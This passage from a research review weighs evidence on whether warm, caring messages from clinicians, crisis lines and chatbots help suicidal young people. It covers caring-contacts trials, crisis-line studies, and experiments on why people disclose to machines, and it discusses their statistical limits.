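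That would be a remarkable result for such a small effort, but Roncete and colleagues treat it cautiously. They also calculated a prediction interval, the range in which the true effect in a new setting would probably fall, of 0.07 to 1.62. A new programme might therefore help a great deal or not at all.

An earlier review had attributed most of the benefit to one trial, which the World Health Organization supported in Brazil, China, India, Iran and Sri Lanka. The treatment group had an hour-long session with a professional and then up to nine calls or visits, which is much more contact than a postcard provides. They died by suicide less often than the control group but, across all the sites, attempted suicide again about as often.

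*Effectiveness of brief interventions and contacts after suicide attempt* (Homan, Marciniak and colleagues, 2026), which has the most recent figure for repeat attempts, reviewed 36 trials with 9,552 adults who had attempted suicide. In the 23 trials used for that figure, the odds of another attempt were 28% lower with the intervention than without it (odds ratio 0.72, 95% confidence interval 0.54 to 0.95).

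The estimate of 0.72 does not measure the effect of caring contacts alone. Of the 36 trials, 17 tested brief psychotherapy, with sessions that averaged about 80 minutes. Another 11 tested remote contact, which included letters, postcards and phone calls as well as cards with coping advice. Homan and colleagues give no separate estimate for remote contact, saying that no eligible studies were available. That is puzzling, because the subgroups they do report account for only 13 of the 23 trials, and some of the other ten presumably tested remote contact. The separate estimate for brief psychotherapy, 0.75, was not statistically significant.

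In *Brief interventions after suicide attempts*, a Mental Elf commentary on this review, Laura Hemming also notes that the strongest evidence is for brief psychotherapy. She adds that after 50 years researchers still don't know whether such programmes work through their content, through practical help, or because the person knows somebody has not forgotten them.

| Meta-analysis | What it pooled | Deaths by suicide | Repeat attempts or self-harm |
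|---|---|---|---|
| Skopp and colleagues | Caring contacts only | Uncertain at one year | Fewer attempts at one year |
| Roncete and colleagues | Brief contact, including calls and meetings | Fewer after more than a year | No significant reduction in self-harm |
| Homan and colleagues | Brief therapy and contact together | No pooled estimate | Fewer attempts |

The results of the three analyses lean towards a benefit but differ on where it lies. A large, dependable effect of caring contacts would probably have produced more consistent results. The most likely explanation seems to be a modest effect that varies from place to place, and the effect of postcards and texts alone could be very small.

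### How many people would benefit

An odds ratio of 0.72 sounds impressive, but its practical meaning depends on how common repeat attempts are to begin with. In one trial that Roncete and colleagues describe, 15% to 17% of patients attempted suicide again, so 15% is a reasonable assumption for people who have recently made an attempt. The calculation converts the risk to odds, applies the odds ratio and converts back:

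1. A risk of 15% equals odds of 0.15 ÷ 0.85, or 0.176.
2. Multiplying by 0.72 gives odds of 0.127.
3. The new risk is 0.127 ÷ 1.127, or about 11.3%.

The risk therefore falls by 3.7 percentage points, which means one person fewer making another attempt for every 27 who receive the intervention. The uncertainty around that number is large:

| Odds ratio | Re-attempt rate | People per re-attempt avoided |
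|---|---|---|
| 0.54, the favourable end of the interval | 8.7% | 16 |
| 0.72, the main estimate | 11.3% | 27 |
| 0.84, after a correction for missing studies | 12.9% | 48 |
| 0.95, the unfavourable end of the interval | 14.4% | 156 |

The third row gives an estimate corrected for unfavourable trials that may never have been published. Homan and colleagues found little other sign of such missing trials and don't put much weight on this correction, but with it the effect is no longer statistically significant.

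Most teenagers who tell a chatbot about suicidal thoughts have not recently left hospital after an attempt, and on average their risk will be lower. If 3% of them went on to make an attempt, the same odds ratio would reduce this to about 2.2%, or one attempt avoided per 122 teenagers. That could still be well worthwhile, because a message costs almost nothing and very many teenagers use chatbots. But this estimate assumes that an effect found in adult hospital patients, many of whom had several sessions of therapy, also applies to teenagers who receive a few kind sentences from software.

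### Trials in young people

There is far less evidence on minors, and most of it comes from programmes that combine messages with something else. Roncete and colleagues found that help after self-harm tended to work better in trials with younger participants, at least between six and twelve months. But they compared trials by average age, and the mean across all the trials was about 32. Help could work better in a trial with an average age of 25 than in one with an average age of 40, but that would not show how well it works for 14-year-olds.

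In the trial most similar to Motto's letters, Robinson and colleagues in Melbourne sent monthly postcards for a year to young people who had sought help. The postcards had no significant effect on suicide-related behaviour. Some participants were over 18, so even this was not strictly a trial in minors.

*A systematic review of existing brief interventions for youth following suicide attempt* (Howe, Andreasen and colleagues, 2026) covers 24 studies of short programmes. The reviewers targeted ages 15 to 24, though several samples had an average age above 30. Eight studies linked a programme to some reduction in suicidal thoughts or behaviour. Six randomised trials, most of them with adolescents, found no significant difference in attempts or deaths. The reviewers left out fully automated programmes, which are the most like a chatbot.

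Three of the trials in adolescents included repeated contact after discharge:

- Rengasamy and Sparks compared a single follow-up call with up to six calls, among 142 adolescents with an average age of 15. The group assigned to more calls reported less suicidal behaviour, but the callers reached only about a third of the participants, so it is hard to see how the calls could account for much of the difference.
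- Yen and colleagues gave 25 adolescents four sessions and up to 11 phone calls. Their rate of suicide attempts did not differ significantly from that of 25 others who had enhanced usual care.
- Czyz and colleagues randomly assigned 80 adolescents in hospital to make a safety plan alone or to add supportive texts, a follow-up call or both.

Reviewers disagree about the last of these. Howe and colleagues report no significant difference in suicide attempts. Van Gelderen and colleagues report that the texts made suicidal urges less intense, made the adolescents more confident of coping, and slightly reduced the risk of suicidal behaviour, but that thoughts of suicide were just as common. The study had 80 participants in four groups, which is too few to be confident either way.

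All of these trials are limited by small samples. A trial would need roughly 1,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in attempts from 15% to 11.3%. The largest randomised trial in adolescents that Howe and colleagues include had 221 participants in total. The null results therefore rule out a very large benefit, but they do not rule out a small harm or a benefit of the size that the adult trials suggest.

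The same review includes a study in which Goldstein and colleagues tested BRITE, a phone app that gives adolescents a personal safety plan and exercises for managing their emotions. Among those hospitalised for a suicide attempt, the ones who received the app made fewer further attempts and went longer before making one. This finding comes from a subgroup and needs repeating. It is still a reason to doubt that only a human can help, and the help the app offered was mainly practical.

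### Automated texts at an Ohio hospital

The largest programme of caring contacts for minors uses automated texts. *Development and Implementation of Postdischarge Text Messages to Adolescents With Suicidal Thoughts* (Thomas, Camacho and colleagues, 2024) describes how Nationwide Children's Hospital in Ohio set up the programme for patients aged 13 to 18 who were leaving its crisis and psychiatric services. Staff wrote the messages with help from a former patient who had survived a suicide attempt, and groups of young patients reviewed them. Everyone received the same eight texts over four months, each with a hopeful picture and details of crisis services. If a patient texted back, an automatic reply thanked them for reaching out and listed the crisis services again.

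Between March 2020 and September 2021, the hospital enrolled 1,888 of the 4,062 patients who were eligible, about one in six of whom were already 18. Many of those not enrolled had no phone, or had parents who preferred to discuss the programme later. Only 44 of the 1,888 were aged 13, so the programme offers little information about the youngest teenagers.

The last text linked to a short survey. Of the 264 patients who answered, 87.9% said the texts had made them feel moderately to very supported, 83% felt moderately to very hopeful, and 86% would have liked to keep receiving the texts.

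These are good ratings for messages that everybody knew, or could easily guess, came from a machine. But only 13.5% of the patients who got the survey completed it, and those who found the texts irritating were probably less likely to respond. The 232 who felt supported are about one in eight of everyone enrolled, and we don't know how the rest felt. Nearly 95% completed the programme, but this only meant that they didn't drop out. The hospital could see whether a text had arrived, but not whether anyone had read it.

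There was also no control group, and the hospital did not report whether the texts affected suicide attempts. The programme is evidence only that many teenagers will accept a kind automated message after a crisis and that some will like it. Feeling supported has value in itself, but it may not reduce attempts. The texts in the military trial were also friendly, and they did not change the main outcomes.

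### How a chatbot's reply differs from a caring contact

| | Caring contact | Chatbot's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Usually a clinician the person has met; in Ohio, a hospital's automated system | Software |
| Frequency | From a few messages to 24, over months or years | A reply to every message, at any hour |
| Who starts it | The sender | The young person |
| What it asks for | Nothing, though it may mention a helpline | Often an answer about safety, and a call to a helpline or an adult |
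| Person behind it | Somebody who wrote it and, in most trials, reads the replies | Usually nobody |
| Timing | After the crisis | Possibly during it |

The most important difference between these letters and a chatbot's replies is probably who starts the contact. A letter that nobody had to write, arriving six months after a patient has left hospital, shows that somebody thought of the patient. A chatbot's reply can't show this, however kind the wording, because it arrives only when the user has just typed something.

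It also matters whether a real person sends the messages. Ng, Diamond and Ang (2024), in *Text2whaiora after a suicide attempt*, asked 17 mental health support workers in New Zealand, all of whom had experienced mental distress themselves, to comment on draft texts for people who had recently attempted suicide. They wanted someone to phone first, so that the recipient would know the texts came from a real person. They liked warm wording but found some of it careless. To someone who had been in hospital two days earlier, "I hope your day's going well" could sound as if the sender had no idea what had happened. The participants were adults in a single discussion group discussing texts from a health service, so their views can't establish what a teenager wants from a chatbot. But they suggest that cheerful wording can seem careless even when the sender means it.

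The Ohio programme falls in between. A machine sent the texts and nobody read the replies, but the texts came from a hospital where staff had recently looked after the patient. A teenager could reasonably take them as a sign that the staff still cared. Most chatbots have no such history with the user.

Motto thought the rule against asking for anything was essential, and it makes sense for a patient who has refused treatment and expects the next letter to be another attempt at persuasion. But a chatbot that has just read a message about suicide can't reasonably follow it, because it needs to find out how much danger the user is in. Its reply is closer in timing to a crisis line call than to a letter. A partial compromise might be to mention crisis services without pressing the user to call, as every text message from Ohio and New Zealand did.

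### What carries over to chatbots

The messages in these trials were short and restrained. Motto's letters expressed hope and concern, and even claimed that the writer "would be glad" to hear back, but they did not promise that the writer would always be there or present the writer as a friend. If such messages help, the benefit doesn't depend on the intimate style that lawmakers most want to restrict, and a chatbot could express concern in much the same way without claiming to be glad. The trials therefore offer some support for keeping ordinary kindness in a chatbot's replies, but almost none for a chatbot that calls itself a teenager's best friend.

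The size of the effect does not carry over to conversational AI, because nobody in these trials received messages from one, nearly all the participants in the larger trials were adults, and most had recently been in hospital. The benefit also seems to come from a series of messages. Motto and Bostrom did not expect a single letter to have much impact and hoped that repeated letters would add up. One warm reply from an AI assistant is much less contact than that, though it might arrive at a more important moment.

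A company could make its chatbot more like a caring contact by having it write first, for instance a week after a user mentioned suicide. That would copy what may be the most important feature of the letters. But it would also closely resemble the messages companies send to bring users back, which are part of what worries supporters of the limits. A teenager might also find it unsettling to hear from a chatbot about something said in a bad moment.

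A more basic problem with using these trials to argue about warmth is that none of them compared a friendly message with a flat one. They compared a friendly message with no message, or added one to usual care. A chatbot that follows strict limits still answers a distressed teenager, so the relevant comparison is between two kinds of reply. To measure the effect of warmth, researchers would have to send one group kind letters and another group equally frequent but purely administrative ones, such as notes confirming the hospital's address and opening hours. If both groups did equally well, the benefit would come from hearing from the hospital at all. A chatbot could then stop being warm with little loss of benefit, provided that it kept answering.

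*Exploring the Impact of the Caring Contacts Intervention* describes a trial of how caring contacts work, in which 510 veterans and service members are to report whether they feel connected to others and feel that they matter. Their answers may show whether these feelings change before suicidal thoughts do. In *Comparative effectiveness of safety planning intervention with instrumental support calls*, Radin, Shaw and colleagues planned to compare caring texts with support calls among adolescents and adults. Both groups also get a safety plan and neither goes without follow-up, so similar results in the two groups would not show that either kind of contact works.

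A third trial is more useful for judging chatbots because it separates the effect of the message from the effect of the person who might answer. Earlier trials usually let people reply, but hospitals tend to send one-way texts because they are cheaper, and it is unknown whether those work as well, according to the American Foundation for Suicide Prevention's *Effectiveness of Two-Way Caring Texts vs One-Way Caring Texts vs Usual Care*. The trial compares both kinds with enhanced usual care in 854 people aged 12 and over. Its registry entry, reproduced in Tundra Space's *Comparing the Effectiveness of Two-Way Caring Contacts Texts vs One-Way Caring Contacts*, lists March 2026 as the completion date. If one-way texts reduce suicidal behaviour as much as two-way ones, then kind words can help even when no human will read the answer, and the case for a chatbot's warmth becomes much stronger.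 If only the two-way texts work, the benefit more likely comes from the specialist who writes back.

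## How empathy from counsellors, clinicians and families affects suicidal young people

People call or text crisis lines during a crisis, whereas caring contacts come afterwards. Callers and texters generally do better when the person who answers is warm. But it is hard to tell whether the warmth helps, because helpers also find it easier to be warm to someone who is already calming down.

### Listening in on crisis calls

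The classic studies of crisis lines used silent monitoring, in which trained observers listen to live calls and rate them. Brian Mishara, a Canadian psychologist, and colleagues monitored 2,611 calls to 14 American centres, with observers scoring what each helper did and how the caller changed during the call. *Comparing Models of Helper Behavior to Actual Practice in Telephone Crisis Intervention* (2007) describes two styles of help. In active listening, the helper reflects back what callers say and lets them work out for themselves what to do. In collaborative problem-solving, the helper asks about the problem and makes a plan with the caller. The quality of help varied greatly between centres, and helpers did not systematically ask about suicide risk.

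Mishara's team then compared the helpers' behaviour with the outcomes of 1,431 crisis calls. Callers ended in a better state when helpers showed empathy and respect, were supportive, made good contact, and worked with them to solve problems. Active listening was not linked to better outcomes.

Empathy was associated with better outcomes and active listening wasn't, perhaps because active listening is a technique, and a helper can repeat a caller's words back while sounding bored. If the finding is right, a chatbot that only paraphrases a teenager's distress would be copying the least useful part of what good helpers do.

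An older study supports the opposite conclusion. In *Effects of Different Telephone Intervention Styles With Suicidal Callers*, Mishara and Daigle sorted the responses of 110 volunteers in 617 calls into 20 categories. Callers became less depressed in 14% of calls, and suicidal urgency fell in 27%. In *How the helping process unfolds for clients in suicidal crises*, Cox, Wojcik and colleagues (2021) cite this study as evidence for listening and the later study as evidence for problem-solving. They suspect that each style helps at a different point in the conversation.

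Cox and colleagues coded every counsellor turn in 269 online chats with suicidal adults. In the 202 chats they rated as resolved, counsellors mostly listened at first and then moved towards problem-solving. In the 67 unresolved chats, counsellors started the same way, but their move towards problem-solving slowed halfway through and then reversed. The overall share of listening was similar, at 63% in resolved chats and 67% in unresolved ones.

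Listening first and planning later may be good advice for counsellors, but the pattern could also arise because a client who rejects every suggestion leaves a counsellor with little to do except listen. The coders also treated refusing a referral as a sign that a chat was unresolved, so the outcome partly measures problem-solving. The sample excluded chats shorter than 30 minutes, so it provides no evidence about people who left early because the counsellor seemed cold.

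### Text and chat services that minors use

Minors make up a large share of the people who use text services. According to Crisis Text Line's *A Decade of Impact Report* (2023), 45% of the service's texters are under 18. Trained volunteers answer the messages, and texters can fill in a short survey afterwards.

Gould, Pisani and colleagues (2022), in *Crisis text-line interventions*, analysed surveys from 85,877 texters, about three-quarters of them under 25. Overall, 86.5% found the conversation helpful. Among suicidal texters, 46.1% felt less suicidal afterwards and 5.1% felt more suicidal, while nearly a quarter skipped the question. Texters' belief that the counsellor was genuinely concerned was more strongly associated with every outcome than anything else the researchers examined.

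| "My counselor was genuinely concerned" | Found it helpful | Felt more hopeful |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly disagree | 14.5% | 8.9% |
| Somewhat disagree | 34.2% | 11.5% |
| Neither | 61.3% | 18.9% |
| Somewhat agree | 88.4% | 38.4% |
| Strongly agree | 98.1% | 62.0% |

These differences are probably too large to take at face value. Texters rated the counsellor and the outcome in the same survey, minutes after the conversation, and someone who feels better is likely to rate both generously. Only 22.5% of texters answered the survey. Crisis Text Line also left out conversations of fewer than ten messages, so a texter who stopped after a cold first reply would not appear in the data.

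Texters aged 13 or younger were more likely than those aged 14 to 24 to feel that the counsellor cared, and had 1.47 times the odds of finding the conversation helpful. But among suicidal texters, the youngest group had 1.56 times the odds of reporting that they felt more suicidal at the end. Gould and colleagues don't explain this finding, but it is a good reason not to treat high ratings from young children as evidence that they are safer.

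Studies of other services had broadly similar results. In an earlier evaluation by Gould's team of the American Lifeline's online chat, under-18s reported better outcomes than older users, and outcomes were again most strongly associated with feeling that the counsellor cared and understood. *Worker Skills Associated with Outcomes in Suicidal-related Youth Chat Sessions* examined 406 chats about suicide or self-harm on a Singapore youth service. Users gave better ratings when workers conveyed acceptance, by telling them that their reactions were normal or pointing out their strengths, and also when workers explained something about mental health, which mainly gives information.

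### What callers to the 988 line remembered

Gould, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *National Suicide Prevention Lifeline (Now 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline)*, interviewed 437 suicidal adults who had called the American suicide line shortly before its number changed to 988 in 2022. On average, the interviews took place 13 days after the call. Nearly 98% of callers said the call had helped, and 88.1% said it had done at least a little to stop them from killing themselves. Even so, 40.8% had thought about suicide again since the call.

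Callers rated their counsellor on connection (including empathy and listening), problem-solving and keeping them safe. Higher ratings on each scale went with lower odds that suicidal thoughts had returned. Per level, connection appears to have the strongest link, with an odds ratio of 0.76 compared with 0.87 for the others. But connection had four levels and the others had eight, because the researchers had merged rare scores, so it is fairer to compare the full scales by multiplying the ratios from the lowest level to the highest.

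| Scale | Levels | Odds ratio per level | Lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connection | 4 | 0.76 | 0.44 |
| Problem-solving | 8 | 0.87 | 0.38 |
| Safety | 8 | 0.87 | 0.38 |

If every step has the same effect, as this rough calculation assumes, connection has no advantage over practical help. The "lowest" level of connection included anyone who gave the counsellor 12 points or fewer out of 15, and the average was nearly 14. The study therefore mostly compares warm counsellors with very warm ones and provides little evidence about cold ones. A caller whose suicidal thoughts had returned might also remember the counsellor less fondly.

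### Whether the warmth causes the improvement

Zhang, Mullainathan and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2020), in *Quantifying the Causal Effects of Conversational Tendencies*, explain why studies like these can mislead. A friendly, easily satisfied texter draws positive language from a counsellor and then reports a good outcome. For someone in a desperate situation, positive language may not be appropriate. In their data from a text crisis service, simple correlations often overestimated the effect of counsellors' behaviour.

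Differences between centres can create the same problem. RAND's *Suicide Prevention Hotlines in California* reports that the share of callers at risk of suicide ranged from 3% to 57% across ten centres. A centre with easier callers could look both warmer and more effective. A caller's mood probably affects the ratings too. In the Crisis Text Line data, texters with high scores for depression or social isolation were less likely to feel that the counsellor was concerned about them. The counsellors may have been colder to them, but a depressed person may also find it harder to believe that anyone cares.

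A randomised trial avoids much of this. Researchers randomised the order in which Lifeline centres had their counsellors trained in Applied Suicide Intervention Skills Training (ASIST), and monitored 1,507 calls from suicidal people. Gould and Cross's *Impact of Applied Suicide Intervention Skills Training* reports that callers were more likely to feel less suicidal, less depressed and more hopeful by the end of the call when a trained counsellor had answered. Yet SPRC's *ASIST's Impact on Crisis Center Counselors* notes that trained counsellors were no more likely than others to show empathy or establish rapport. The improvement was linked instead to exploring callers' reasons for living and the people they could turn to.

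The trial shows that a crisis line can get better results without becoming warmer, so something other than extra warmth seems to have helped these callers. Warmth could still have been necessary, since many of the counsellors were probably warm before the training. The trial therefore does not show that a crisis line could become colder without harming callers.

*Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures* (Spahn, Spangenberg and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 24 studies of easily accessible help for suicidal adults. Distress or suicidal thoughts consistently fell after contact with phone and text crisis services, although most studies measured only short-term effects. The reviewers call for randomised trials where feasible. People often contact a crisis line at their worst moment, so some would have felt better an hour later anyway.

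### Trials of supportive therapy

Two American trials randomly assigned suicidal adolescents to different treatments and used a mainly supportive one as the comparison. In one, Elizabeth McCauley and colleagues (2018) assigned 173 adolescents at high risk of suicide either to supportive therapy, which emphasised acceptance and belonging, or to dialectical behaviour therapy, which combines acceptance with training in how to manage emotions. After six months, about 10% of those in dialectical behaviour therapy had attempted suicide, compared with about 21% in supportive therapy. The difference was no longer statistically significant over the following six months.

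Guy Diamond and colleagues (2019) compared supportive therapy with a family therapy that aims to repair trust between adolescents and their parents, in a trial of 129 adolescents. Suicidal thoughts fell by similar amounts in both groups. Neither trial had an untreated group, so some of the improvement may have happened without treatment. *Suicide Prevention in Youth*, a 2025 review, reports that none of the recent large trials it covers reduced suicidal thoughts or attempts. Acceptance from a therapist is probably worth having, but the first trial suggests that teenagers at high risk also need practical skills.

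### Invalidation by family and peers

Invalidation means dismissing or punishing a feeling, such as by telling a crying child that she has nothing to cry about. Marsha Linehan, the psychologist who developed dialectical behaviour therapy, argued that children who are repeatedly treated this way don't learn to name or calm their emotions. Some may then turn to self-harm to cope.

Shirley Yen and colleagues (2015) followed 99 adolescents for six months after they entered hospital because of suicide risk. Boys who felt invalidated by their families were more likely to have another suicidal crisis, but the study found no such link among girls. Adolescents of either sex who felt invalidated by their peers were more likely to injure themselves.

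Following adolescents over time is better than asking about everything at once, because a later crisis can't have caused an earlier feeling. But the most severely depressed adolescents might both feel more invalidated and be more likely to harm themselves, and parents worn out by months of emergencies may respond worse. When a result appears in only one sex in a sample this small, chance is also a serious possibility.

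Some experimental evidence suggests that invalidation is upsetting in itself. Chad Shenk and Alan Fruzzetti (2011) gave university students stressful arithmetic and randomly assigned them to hear validating or invalidating responses to how they felt. The students who heard invalidating responses had more negative emotion and faster heart rates. This is close to the comparison missing from the caring-contact trials, since everyone got a reply and only its kindness varied. But the participants were adults stressed by arithmetic, and a faster heart rate is weak evidence about the risk of a suicide attempt.

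### When a first disclosure goes badly

Many parents cannot respond to their child's suicidal thoughts because they do not know about them. Jason Jones and colleagues (2019) asked 5,137 American adolescents aged 11 to 17, and a parent of each, about the adolescent's suicidal thoughts. Half of the parents whose child reported having thought about killing themselves were unaware of these thoughts.

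When a young person tells someone they feel suicidal, the listener may panic, get angry or refuse to believe it. This could convince the young person that telling people is pointless and keep them quiet next time, though there is little evidence for this. Laura Frey and colleagues (2016) surveyed 74 people who had survived a suicide attempt and found that those whose families had reacted more positively to their disclosures had fewer symptoms of depression. But the participants were adults looking back, and someone who is depressed now may remember a reaction as worse than it was. It would be unethical to run a trial in which parents respond badly on purpose.

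Interviews show more directly how a poor response can end a conversation. In *Put your personality into the call*, Australian men described hanging up on crisis lines without getting the help they wanted because they felt no authentic connection with the counsellor. They wanted warmth early in the call. In *Experiences and Perceptions of Crisis Text Services*, 39 young American adults who had had suicidal thoughts were interviewed. They valued the privacy of texting but disliked generic replies. A formulaic reply may therefore put some people off even when its wording is kind. It is unclear whether teenagers react the same way, but they can leave a chat just as easily.

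### Feeling like a burden

The interpersonal theory of suicide, which the psychologist Thomas Joiner proposed in 2005, offers one explanation of why other people's responses might matter so much. According to the theory, people want to die when they feel both that they don't belong and that they are a burden to others, and see no prospect of either changing. To make a serious attempt, they must also have become less afraid of death and pain, for instance through earlier self-harm. The girl in the invented example who wrote "nobody would notice if I was gone" was expressing the feeling that she didn't belong.

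If the theory is right, a kind response could reduce the wish to die by showing people that they matter to someone, and a dismissive one could confirm their fears. Carol Chu and colleagues (2017) tested the theory in a meta-analysis of 122 samples. People who felt both disconnected from others and like a burden had more suicidal thoughts, as the theory predicts, but the combined effect was modest. Other combinations of the same factors predicted suicide risk about as well, which weakens the support for the theory's account of how they combine.

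An earlier review by Jennifer Ma and colleagues (2016) found more consistent support for the link with feeling like a burden than for the link with not belonging. Most of the research measured everything at one time, so hopelessness could easily be making people feel like a burden rather than the reverse. Heidi Hjelmeland and Birthe Loa Knizek (2020) argue more fundamentally that a few internal states can't explain all suicides, and that the theory neglects people's circumstances and culture. If a teenager's father hits him, his main problem is the violence rather than how he perceives his relationships.

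The theory also suggests that a listener could relieve one of these feelings without relieving the other. A teenager may find it easier to confide in a chatbot because she can't burden it in the way she fears burdening her mother. But she can't learn from the chatbot's patience whether her mother would mind hearing about her distress. She would have to tell her mother to find out, so on this theory a warm reply from the chatbot would help most if it made her more willing to do that.

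## Why young people disclose to a chatbot, and whether its tone matters

Many young people who think about suicide tell nobody. *Characterizing Silence*, a study of what adolescents keep from their families and friends, cites research by Fox and colleagues in which 22% of adolescents with suicidal thoughts and 27% of those who had attempted suicide had not told anyone. In *Non-disclosing youth*, McGillivray, Rheinberger and colleagues (2022) surveyed 513 Australians aged 16 to 25 who had had suicidal thoughts and had seen a mental health professional. About 39% had never told the professional about these thoughts.

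Some of these young people may confide in a chatbot because it is kind, and limiting its warmth could stop them. But they may confide mainly because it isn't a person, in which case they might tell a less warm chatbot just as much.

### What makes it hard to tell a person

*Characteristics of Disclosure of Suicidal and Nonsuicidal Behaviors*, a study of adolescents in treatment, reviews earlier findings on why they stay silent about these behaviors. Many feel ashamed, or expect friends and family to reject them or find them a burden. Others worry that a professional will tell their parents or send them to hospital.

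A chatbot seems to remove all of these obstacles. A teenager can confide in it without starting gossip at school or leaving anyone worried, and she will probably assume that her mother won't be contacted. The last point is the least certain, because it depends on what the company does with the conversation.

Adults who have turned to AI in a crisis give similar reasons. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) collected written accounts from 53 of them through the charity Mental Health America. A third feared that people would judge them, 26% feared burdening someone, and 32% had no professional or friend available at the time. Some had fallen out with the person they would normally have confided in. One respondent's problem was with a boyfriend who was also their only support. A teenager in conflict with her parents may be in a similar position.

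More than half of these adults had never tried a helpline. But the study can't show how common these reasons are, because it included only people who had used AI in a crisis, and nearly 80% of them were satisfied with the AI. Only four said active suicidal thoughts led them to the chatbot.

### Experiments on confiding in a machine

People may not know why they confide in a machine, so it helps to run experiments that change one thing at a time. *It's Only a Computer* (Gratch, Lucas and colleagues, 2014) reports an experiment in which adults talked to an animated on-screen interviewer, who asked about their sleep, mood and other symptoms. The researchers told some participants that a computer controlled the interviewer and others that a person in the next room was watching and choosing her replies. They separately varied whether a computer or a person was really in control, so that they could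 distinguish the effect of believing that somebody was listening from the effect of how well the system worked.

People were less guarded when they thought they were talking to a computer. They reported less fear of being judged, averaging 16.5 compared with 18.6 for those who thought a person was in control, and scored lower on a questionnaire that detects attempts to look good. Whether a person was really in control made no difference to either measure. The paper gives an effect size of 0.75 standard deviations for fear of judgement, but its averages and standard errors imply about 0.4, which is a moderate effect.

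The interviewer nodded, smiled and said things like "I'm sorry to hear that" in every version. The experiment therefore shows that a sympathetic machine can be less intimidating than a sympathetic human, but it didn't test a cold one. Gratch and colleagues also measured how people felt about disclosing, not how much they disclosed. They recruited 239 people but analysed only 154, partly because they dropped everyone who hadn't believed what they were told.

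In a second paper, led by Lucas, people were more honest about their symptoms when they believed no human was observing, according to USC Today. They also showed more sadness on their faces, which is harder to fake than an answer on a questionnaire.

A later study by the same group compared an automated interviewer with the health form that American soldiers fill in after a deployment. Open Minds' *Virtual Interviewer Helps Veterans Disclose Post Traumatic Stress Disorder* describes the first part, which involved 29 service members and included an anonymous version of the form. The soldiers reported more symptoms to the interviewer than on either version of the form. They could also fill in the anonymous form without being judged, so the interviewer's friendly manner may have encouraged disclosure beyond what privacy did. But an interviewer also asks follow-up questions, which would bring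 out more symptoms however friendly it was.

Yokotani, Takagi and Wakashima (2018), in *Advantages of Virtual Agents over Clinical Psychologists during Comprehensive Mental Health Interviews*, found that people don't always tell a machine more. Each of 55 Japanese university students had one interview with a virtual agent and one with an experienced clinical psychologist. They felt more rapport with the psychologist and told him about more symptoms, but disclosed more sexual problems to the agent. The comparison was uneven, because the psychologist's interviews were longer and covered the students' whole lives, while the agent asked mainly about current symptoms. Still, the exception for sexual problems makes sense, because a machine's advantage is probably largest for whatever a person finds most shameful, which for many teenagers would include suicidal thoughts.

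Disclosing something doesn't necessarily make a person feel better. To test whether it does, Annabell Ho, Jeff Hancock and Adam Miner randomly assigned people to talk about either their feelings or plain facts with a partner they believed to be a chatbot or a person. Ho describes the design in Public Health Post's *Chatbot Chats to Improve Health*. The 98 participants got as much emotional and psychological benefit from confiding in the supposed chatbot as from confiding in a person, according to *Replika in the Metaverse*, an article on the ethics of machine empathy. Talking about feelings helped more than talking about facts, whether participants thought their partner was a chatbot or a person.

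This result is some evidence against the view that kind words help only when somebody means them, but it doesn't refute it. The "chatbot" was a person typing, so the replies were as good as a human's, and the participants were not in a suicidal crisis. A student who has had a stressful week may only need to put it into words, while someone who believes that nobody would miss her may need to know that a person has heard her.

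These experiments also suggest that reminding a teenager she is talking to an AI could make disclosure easier, if people open up because they believe no human is judging them. A chatbot that acts like a close friend might lose some of this advantage, because people care what a friend thinks of them. However, participants in the 2014 experiment heard about the computer only once, before they started, so the result may not apply to reminders that interrupt a conversation.

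### Experiments on the chatbot's manner

No experiment appears to have varied a chatbot's warmth and measured whether minors disclose suicidal thoughts. Kim and colleagues tested adolescents but measured liking, trust and closeness, not disclosure. Nearly all the available experiments involve adults with ordinary problems, and most vary something close to warmth rather than warmth itself.

Familiarity can make people less comfortable disclosing to a chatbot. In *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions* (2025), participants talked on two days to a chatbot that presented itself either as a companion that remembered them or as a stranger meeting them for the first time in each conversation. When the first conversation was about feelings, people were more comfortable disclosing to the stranger, which seemed more anonymous and less judgemental, while the companion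 could seem intrusive. When the first conversation was about facts, this difference disappeared and people enjoyed the companion more.

A teenager who brings up suicide in her first conversation with a chatbot resembles the first group, and one who has used it for homework all year resembles the second. The relational style might therefore put off one and suit the other. But the experiment measured how comfortable people felt, which may not predict how much they would disclose.

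Chatbots' claims to have feelings, which many of the proposed limits would restrict, have produced mixed results. In experiments by Lee and colleagues, people disclosed more deeply over several weeks to a chatbot that talked about its own feelings. *Uncanny Valley in Conversation* (2026) cites similar findings, but also others in which even very personal revelations from a chatbot didn't create intimacy. In another experiment, reported by PsyPost, people opened up more to a chatbot that had a human name and introduced itself as human. The effects were small, people judged the chatbot more harshly when it didn't live up to the introduction, and no responsible company could use this method with a child.

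There is even less evidence on children. *When AI chatbots understand emotions* (2026) mentions a virtual-reality study in which animated characters told children about themselves in different emotional tones. Children formed closer bonds with cheerful characters, but quietly sad ones drew more empathy and made the children more likely to disclose. If this holds for chatbots, the tone that makes a child fond of a chatbot may not be the one that helps the child talk. That would make it easier to limit attachment without limiting disclosure, but one study of animated characters is very little evidence.

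Changes unrelated to warmth can also increase disclosure. In *Alter egos alter engagement* (You, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), 96 students talked briefly with a chatbot about their wellbeing. The study found that a perspective-taking exercise could increase both how much they disclosed and how deeply. A company that had to make its chatbot less affectionate might offset some of the lost disclosure this way.

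### What users mean by empathy

Interviews give some idea of which parts of warmth matter. For *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes*, Cao, Laabadli and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 American adults who had felt that a chatbot was empathetic. Almost all said they had shared more as a result, including details of grief and trauma. Yet most did not believe that the chatbot shared their feelings or cared about them. They opened up because it seemed to understand their situation, acknowledged how they felt and gave useful help.

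This fits the warm reply without claimed feelings better than the relational one. If adults disclose to a chatbot that they know doesn't care, then "it breaks my heart" may add little to "that sounds painfully lonely". But the participants differed. One man found it easier to say embarrassing things to a computer program. A young woman said she would talk less about her trauma if the chatbot seemed fake or robotic, so a rule that suits him might lead her to disclose less.

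Sympathy could also backfire. When a chatbot failed at a task and then responded to the user's irritation instead of fixing the mistake, some participants felt manipulated and less willing to open up. A teenager who asks what to do about a frightening situation at home and gets only sympathy may react the same way.

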